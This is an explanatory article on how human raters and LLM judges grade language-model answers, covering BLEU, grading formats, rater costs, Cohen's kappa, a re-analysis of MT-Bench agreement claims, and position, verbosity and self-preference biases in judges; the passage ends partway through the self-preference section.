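# Human raters and LLM judges: how reliable they are, how they are biased, and how to combine them

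## How people and language models grade answers

A developer who changes a language model needs to know whether its answers got better or worse. A program can check some answers, such as the result of a sum or code that comes with tests. But many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Two summaries of the same article can both be good with hardly a sentence in common, and the same is true of legal memos and replies to angry customers, so someone has to read and grade them. Human raters used to do this, whether they were crowd workers, users of the product or experts in the field. Since about 2023, developers have given a growing share of the grading to LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) prompted to grade a model's output or behaviour. People still grade a smaller share, partly to check the judges.

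### Word-overlap scores

Before LLM judges, the standard way to grade answers automatically was to count the words an answer shared with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts runs of one to four words. For each length, it computes the share of runs in the answer that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of those shares and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference.

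BLEU ranked translation systems fairly well. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) cites an early test in which BLEU scores matched human judgments of five systems, but it also describes BLEU's main defect, which is that it gives no credit for a synonym or paraphrase missing from the reference. This defect makes BLEU a poor measure of conversation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. Liu and colleagues also had people rate replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and four-word BLEU was 0.34 for Twitter conversations and 0.12 for technical chats about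 the Ubuntu operating system, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, the ratings from two random halves of the human judges correlated at about 0.95.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function with four inputs: the type of verdict wanted, the criteria, the item to grade (one answer, two, or a whole list) and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a verdict, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improving the answer.

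In practice, the inputs all go into one prompt. For example, in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave their judges an instruction and two responses. They told the judges to check each formatting requirement in turn, ignore the responses' length and order, and answer only with A or B for the better response, or C for a tie.

A reference answer matters most when the judge may not know the right answer or may be misled by the answers it is grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included one. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers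 in the prompt had misled it.

### Three grading formats

In the simplest format, the judge reads one answer and gives it a single score, say from 1 to 7. This takes only one verdict per answer. But two answers of slightly different quality often get the same score, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to detect, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. The verdicts also don't always produce a consistent ranking. Li and colleagues note that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, and that an answer that scored 5 can lose a direct comparison to one that scored 4.

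A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge uses to check an answer point by point. A rubric for a legal memo might award points for structure and substance and deduct some for an invented case. The separate verdicts are one kind of fine-grained feedback. From them a developer can learn what to fix, which is not possible from a single score or a lost comparison. However, somebody must write the rubric first, and it covers only what that person thought of.

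The most direct test with experts of which format tracks quality best comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys graded work on the same 30 legal tasks by rubric and by pairwise comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the work at three quality levels, which the researchers set through the prompt, so they knew the intended order. The comparisons recovered that order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. LLM judges showed the same pattern. The gap is smaller for single judgments, where the version meant to be better had a win rate of 0.669 with comparisons and 0.542 with rubrics. The result also rests on one set of rubrics and one way of making a draft worse.

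By contrast, Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts were easier to sway than absolute scores. They took pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge grade the pair again. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, while the verdict from absolute scores flipped in only 9%. On a second set, where both answers followed all the instructions by design, the judges gave equal absolute scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. The judges were open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, well behind today's best, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger models.

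The experiments vary different things, so I would not call their results contradictory. Putting two answers side by side magnifies whatever difference there is, which was quality in the attorneys' drafts and tone in the rewritten answers. Comparison therefore suits a choice between two versions with similar styles, but it is risky where one version has learned to sound confident. A hybrid may be better than either method. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, reports that a pairwise judge with the rubric in its prompt matched absolute rubric grading on US exams, though nobody has yet tested comparisons that give a reason for each criterion.

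### Human raters and what they cost

Crowd workers, hired by the task through platforms such as Prolific, are suited to producing large numbers of simple labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. Discarded responses can make crowd labels more expensive than advertised. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) puts crowd labels for the meaning of "they" at $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some workers' responses, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

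Raters can still misunderstand a task after training and with written guidelines. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), two students labeling restaurant reviews marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it unlabeled, as the guidelines required.

Domain experts can catch a wrong dosage or a bad indemnity clause, but they are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. Yang and colleagues valued their attorneys' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who supplied the attorneys, and at about $48,500 in total. Users cost little and bring their own questions. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. However, users may have no way to tell whether the answer they liked was true.

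Given these prices, developers tend to use human graders sparingly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends using them to calibrate model-based graders, and notes that human grading is expensive and slow and often requires experts.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement repeats under the same conditions, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C is perfectly reliable because it always shows the same figure, but it has no validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Running a judge five times and averaging the results can reduce random error, but it leaves systematic error unchanged.

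*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven LLM judges respond to changes in substance and ignore changes in presentation. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's wording or layout, which should not have affected the verdict. Others changed its substance, for example by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", and human annotators confirmed which way the correct verdict should move. At a setting where the judges held steady on 94.5% of the harmless edits, they reacted to only 31.9% of the substantive ones.

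Sometimes a judge errs because researchers asked it the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to count the falsehoods that cooperating AI agents asserted. The judge flagged any incompatible statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring, so a better model would not have helped.

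### Kappa, sensitivity and specificity

To check a judge, researchers have people and the judge grade the same outputs, which form a calibration sample. The obvious statistic is the share of verdicts on which they agree. But two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck, and Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each grader assigned passes and fails at random, at their own usual rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

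Sensitivity and specificity measure a judge's errors on good and bad outputs separately. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Both are calculated as if the human verdict were correct.

Suppose a human and a judge each grade 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
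| Human fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. By chance they would both pass 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the answers and both fail 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, so p_e is 0.74. That gives κ = 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. Sensitivity is 75/80, about 94%, and specificity is 5/20, or 25%.

The judge in the table agrees with the human on 80 of the 100 answers, but so would a program that passed every answer unread, with a κ of 0 and a specificity of 0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that such a judge gives a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. The judge in the table is a little better, but it still passes 15 of the 20 bad answers, and its overall pass rate is 90%, compared with the human's 80%.

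Real judges can behave much like this one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would still agree with the human experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. These results cover only one task, and newer models may do better. Measuring the judges' accuracy required human labels, and annotating the outputs of five of the models took an estimated 200 person-hours.

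κ has blind spots of its own. It shrinks when one category dominates: *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59. It also gives no hint of whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. For numerical grades, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds correlations and the average size of the deviation, because a judge that is always two points too harsh can correlate almost perfectly with the examiners.

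### Human agreement as a yardstick

People also disagree with one another, so the usual standard for a judge is how closely human raters agree among themselves. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.801 between human raters and calls a judge "human-like" if its average κ is within one standard deviation of that. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge that decided whether an answer came from memory had a κ of 0.77 with the consensus of five experts, while κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The researchers took this and similar results as support for using LLM judges on the whole benchmark. The 2023 claim that made LLM judges popular also compared judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, on the question set MT-Bench.

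This is a sensible minimum standard, but a judge can meet it and still be wrong. Suppose a second human also passes 80 answers, 70 of which the human in the table passed too. The two humans agree on 80% of the answers, just as the human and the judge did. But the second human is as likely to pass an answer the first failed as to fail one the first passed, so the pass rate stays at 80%, whereas the judge's disagreements raise it to 90%. Averaging over thousands of answers largely cancels out the second human's disagreements but not the judge's.

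The human raters may also share a mistake. Yang and colleagues caution that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality. Across five public sets of labels, Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that used only surface form, not meaning, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge that picked up the same cues would also agree well with the raters. Detecting the shared mistake requires answers whose quality was set in advance, like the attorneys' three levels of draft.

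Studies that compare LLM judges with human raters don't always give them the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to validate LLM judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one of these studies didn't define "fluency" for the judge. Even a high correlation between the human and LLM scores is therefore hard to interpret.

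When experts legitimately disagree, grading in line with the majority can penalize a sound answer. *SoK* describes a Thai bar-exam study in which the grading rules did not cover a point and three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

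## MT-Bench: the 2023 claim of human-level agreement and its 2026 re-test

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 newer judges on the same questions and argued that raw agreement makes judges look far better than they are. Their measurements are useful, but part of the gap they report comes from comparing two different sets of verdicts.

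### The questions and the voters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and the humanities, and every question has a follow-up. In one example, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained on conversations.

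The 58 human raters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers paid $20 for judging 20 questions. They saw two anonymous answers side by side, with nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, and picked a winner or a tie. They cast about 3,000 votes in total. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. For a second comparison, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena, where voters ask their own questions.

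### Tests of position and verbosity bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. Renaming the assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56%, so part of its bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

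The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. Developers testing whether a small change improved a model are usually comparing answers that are close in quality.

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. The researchers also looked for self-preference but had too little data to settle the question.

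The MT-Bench paper's main remedy for position bias was to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count the pair as a tie unless the same answer won both times. Choosing the order at random for each pair takes half as many runs. Over many pairs, position bias then helps both models equally often, although any single verdict may still be wrong.

GPT-4 graded math questions better when it first solved each problem separately and the researchers put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference. Asking it to solve the problem and grade the answers in one go worked less well, still failing in 6 of 20 trials, because GPT-4 often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading.

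### Agreement with and without ties

With the order swapped, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed as follows:

| MT-Bench votes | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening question, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Opening question, ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 85% | 82% | 50% |

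The well-known figure of over 80% agreement excludes ties. It covers only the votes where both GPT-4 and the human picked a winner, which were 859 of 1,343 for the opening questions. Zheng and colleagues counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, so the figure leaves out those pairs too.

In the Chatbot Arena comparison without ties, Claude-v1 agreed with the voters 84% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4 (87%), even though it had failed the position test badly. With ties included, Claude-v1 fell to 53% and GPT-4 to 64%. Claude-v1 looked good in the first comparison because that comparison left out about half of the votes.

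A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and they calculated that a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with individual raters on the opening questions 81% of the time with ties and 90% without. Those figures are inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, but GPT-4's 66% with ties is still well below the corresponding 81%.

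Finally, agreement depends on how much the compared models differ in strength. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes for pairs of models with similar win rates, and on nearly all of them for the most unequal pairs. The 85% average thus partly reflects the choice of six models of very different strength.

### The 2026 re-test

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The oldest judge was Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges worked through three benchmarks:

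- 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, with human votes for A, B or a tie
- 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer
- 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one answer marked as preferred and one as rejected

All the judges used the same prompt and a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most probable next word. The researchers also switched off or limited the reasoning that some models do before they answer. This made the judges easier to compare, but some might do better with reasoning on.

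On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human votes 78.8% to 85.1% of the time, but their κ was only 0.376 to 0.511. The gap between the two was at least 33.8 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels, agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a κ near 0.48, which is moderate at best.

### Does 85% agreement mean a κ of 0.48?

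The arithmetic doesn't support that conversion. With three balanced labels, chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement gives κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is one half and κ is 0.70. For 85% agreement to give a κ of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%, which would happen if both graders chose one particular label about 83% of the time. The labels in MT-Bench are much more balanced than that. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found 158 votes for A, 145 for B and 97 ties in a random sample of 400 pairs.

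The explanation is how ties are counted. Norman and colleagues follow the 2023 study in leaving ties out of the agreement figure, but their κ values only make sense if ties are included. Soumik tested five of the same judges on MT-Bench and counted ties in both agreement and κ, so his results can be used to check this.

| Judge | Agreement without ties (Norman and colleagues) | Agreement with ties (Soumik) | κ (Norman and colleagues) | κ (Soumik) |
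|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 66.0% | 0.447 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 65.0% | 0.451 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 65.0% | 0.465 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 63.5% | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 58.0% | 0.440 | 0.358 |

For four of the five judges, the two κ values are within 0.03 of each other, and they follow from the agreement rate with ties included. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its verdicts and the human votes in Soumik's sample give a chance agreement of 37.6%, so κ = (0.660 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.455. Of the drop from 82.9% agreement to a κ of 0.447, roughly 17 points come from including ties and about 21 from correcting for chance. This split is approximate because the two studies used different samples and prompts.

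Ties lower the LLM judges' agreement with human raters so much because the judges rarely call one. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 3% of the pairs a tie, compared with 24% for the human raters. On most pairs that the human called a tie, the judge picked a winner and so disagreed.

JudgeBench, where every pair has a correct answer, provides another check. Kimi K2.5 agreed with the benchmark's labels 86.4% of the time. With two balanced classes, that rate implies a κ of 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Norman and colleagues report.

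So 85% agreement does not mean a κ of 0.48, but the κ values themselves seem right for three-way verdicts. Whether they are bad depends on how well people do on the same task. The 2023 study found that two humans agreed 63% of the time on opening questions and 67% on follow-ups, with ties included. If the labels are distributed as in Soumik's sample, two humans would agree by chance about 35% of the time, which gives a κ of roughly 0.43 for opening questions and 0.50 for follow-ups. The 21 judges' values, from 0.38 to 0.51, cover much the same range.

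On this estimate, the 2023 claim still holds in the re-test, where the judges agree with a human rater about as well as another human rater does. But human raters disagree with each other so often that this is a low standard, which is easy to miss when ties are excluded and the agreement percentage is high.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The noise in the human votes also makes MT-Bench a poor tool for choosing a judge. The κ values of all 21 judges are within 0.135 of one another on MT-Bench, but range from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench and from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench.

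The order of the judges changes too. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where its κ is only 0.283. DeepSeek V3.2 falls from third to thirteenth, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the top four on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the fourth judge and the seventeenth differ by only 0.054 in κ, and with about 2,400 pairs the sampling error of a single κ is about ±0.03, so ranks in the middle of that table mean very little. The differences on JudgeBench are too large to be noise. They arise because people voting on MT-Bench chose the answer they liked better, whereas a judge on JudgeBench has to find the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B seems to be about as good as other models at predicting what people like, but much worse at noticing errors.

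A developer who relied on MT-Bench alone would also have missed most of the recent progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, κ on MT-Bench hardly changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), while on JudgeBench it rose from 0.309 to 0.487 and then 0.606. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

### Judges that repeat themselves and are still biased

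Norman and colleagues also reran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same pairs. They used Krippendorff's α to measure how well each judge's verdicts repeated. This statistic is related to κ but works for more than two sets of verdicts, and it equals 1 when all of them match. The most repeatable judge on MT-Bench was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, which scored 0.992, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988.

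Both judges were also among the most sensitive to answer order. When the researchers swapped the two answers, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 12.2% and 21.9%. A judge that always favours the answer in the same position will give the same verdict on a pair every time the order is the same, so its test-retest score can be nearly perfect.

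Norman and colleagues report position bias of 0.192 and 0.125 for these two judges, above the limit of 0.10 that they propose for a judge in use. They define this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons, across both orders, that the first answer wins. The published numbers don't quite fit that definition. If Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, always in favour of the same position, that position would win about 59% of the time. Unless ties were common, the bias would then be about 0.09, half the reported value. The 0.192 looks more like the difference between the two positions' win rates. It is therefore unclear which measure the 0.10 limit applies to, but this doesn't affect the rates of changed verdicts.

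A judge can be highly repeatable and also show little position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 on the reruns and changed only 3.5% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped, and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well. Weaker judges tend to show more position bias on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench.

Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but his result doesn't contradict the one from MT-Bench because he measured the bias on pairs of identical answers. A judge can call such a pair a tie just by detecting that the answers match. The 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie every time, but they had strong position bias on answers that were only similar.

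A careless set-up can make a judge look good for the wrong reason. One common way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks "A" gets everything right. Every judge's κ is then 0, because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the pairs before they could evaluate the judges.

Swapping the order of the answers remains the usual remedy, but whether it raises agreement depends on the data. In Soumik's experiments on MT-Bench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes from 63.5% to 68.2%, probably because the extra ties matched some of the ties that people had declared. On LLMBar, where each pair has a clearly better answer and a worse one with superficial appeal, he found that swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. When a judge is right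 in one order and wrong in the other, swapping turns the pair into a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar. A single verdict on such a pair would have been right half the time. When every pair has a winner, it makes more sense to use swapping to find unstable verdicts, and then have a person or a better judge decide those pairs.

### Has verbosity bias disappeared?

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that people who test judges with a standard pairwise prompt no longer need to make verbosity a prominent part of their tests.

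Soumik found clear signs of length bias. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short answers, averaging 64 words, to 50 questions and then expand them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. Since the content was the same, he expected a fair judge to declare a tie. For every verdict, he checked which answer was actually longer, then subtracted the share of wins for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. An earlier version of his analysis had mistakenly treated the answer in a particular position as the longer one.

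The corrected scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answers at −0.12. All five judges could recognize when extra length was useful. On another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was a good answer cut off partway, they all chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

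All five judges are also among the 21 in the other study, so newer models can't explain the conflict. It probably comes from how the two studies measure verbosity bias. The MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in quality as well as length. A correlation across them therefore mixes any bias toward long answers with cases where the longer or shorter answer won on quality, and the two effects can cancel out. Soumik's pairs hold the content roughly constant, so they test verbosity bias more directly.

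The correlations are also oddly close to zero. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by around 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 judges have values below 0.011, and 17 are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their values should resemble one another, but that doesn't fully explain why they are all so small. One possible cause, though this is only a guess, is that the analysis pooled both orders but recorded the winner by position and the length by answer, which would make the two orders cancel out. The near-zero values are therefore only weak evidence that a judge ignores length.

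With only 50 pairs, Soumik's scores have a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so only the results for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. No people rated the pairs, and some readers might also prefer the fuller version. The scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik told the judges to analyse the answers step by step. Developers would do better to test their own judge and prompt with padded copies of real answers than to assume either result will hold.

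Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same experiments. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human raters, one of whom was Soumik, chose it 57% of the time.

### What repeated runs can fix

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. Most questions were much more stable, with medians of 4% and 6%, but on 28% of them more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the majority verdict of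 all 50 runs with 95% probability.

These numbers are close to a worst case. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and left the temperature at its default of 1, which makes the output more random. He also varied the order of the answers from run to run, so some of the apparent randomness may be position bias. His finding that answer "A" won on 21 of the 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether "A" was always the first answer shown.

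Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on answers from ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped at a rate of about 5% on two pairwise benchmarks, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.13% on one of them. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. These figures may not carry over to other set-ups, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less steady than average in Norman and colleagues' reruns. The remaining variation probably has technical causes, such as rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing, but Ayyagari did not test them.

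Most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three, the top five and every other top group in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Differences between judges did not average out. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Sonnet judges disagreed about which model was better in 18% to 29% of pairs, although cut-off answers may have affected that figure. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models for which he expected a particular winner, for example because one was a newer version of the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of these expectations in every run, but only 8 held up with all the judges that tested them. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would not have revealed this disagreement. Judges from other model families can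 reveal it, but only where they don't share the same error.

A majority vote over repeated runs can make a judge's verdicts more repeatable while strengthening a consistent bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a judge picks the one shown first 70% of the time. The second answer has a 30% chance of winning a single run, but only about an 8% chance of winning a majority vote over 11 runs in the same order.

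If the developer splits the runs evenly between the two orders, the judge's preference for the answer shown first helps both answers equally. Swapping the order doesn't correct verbosity bias, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap. To measure that bias, a developer needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality, or human verdicts on the pairs the judge compared.

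## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

Developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, to write answers and to grade them. If the judge then picks its own answers more often than a competitor's, the win rate can't show whether those answers are better or whether the judge has a self-preference, which means that it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants.

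### Deserved and undeserved preference

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a competitor's on 100 questions, and experts have independently marked the better answer:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the competitor's | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts prefer the judge's answer | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Experts prefer the competitor's | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge picks its own answer on 70 of the 100 questions, 20 more than an even split. But the experts rated its answer better on 60, so only 10 of the extra wins are undeserved. The judge also errs more often in its own favour. It disagrees with the experts on 38% of the questions where the competitor's answer was better, but on only 8% of those where its own was better.

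Experiments should count both kinds of error, because a fair but mediocre judge also picks some of its own bad answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' difficulty in grading hard questions. It also cites a finding that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are objectively better.

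Expert labels are expensive, so most experiments instead compare how different judges score the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* what goes wrong when an experiment doesn't do this. They had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four families, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own output, so the experiment tested whether judges favour answers from other models in their own family. An answer scored 1 if it won in both presentation orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order.

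The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, measured against the scores that the other three judges gave the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620, compared with 0.544 from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, compared with 0.421. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family and for other families would make only Qwen look biased, because the Qwen judge gave other families' answers 0.460 and the Yi judge gave them 0.501. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. This average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard.

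Awuni and colleagues also checked this against human verdicts. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Adding those labels to a regression barely changed the same-family effect (0.370 without them, 0.382 with them), so the quality differences that people could see did not explain it. However, the judges were weak. They matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time and reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Those pairs were scored as draws, which hides any favouritism in them, so the true effect may be larger.

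### Recognition or predictability

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human raters. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans did, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the differences were small and the data limited, the researchers did not conclude whether LLM judges favour their own answers.

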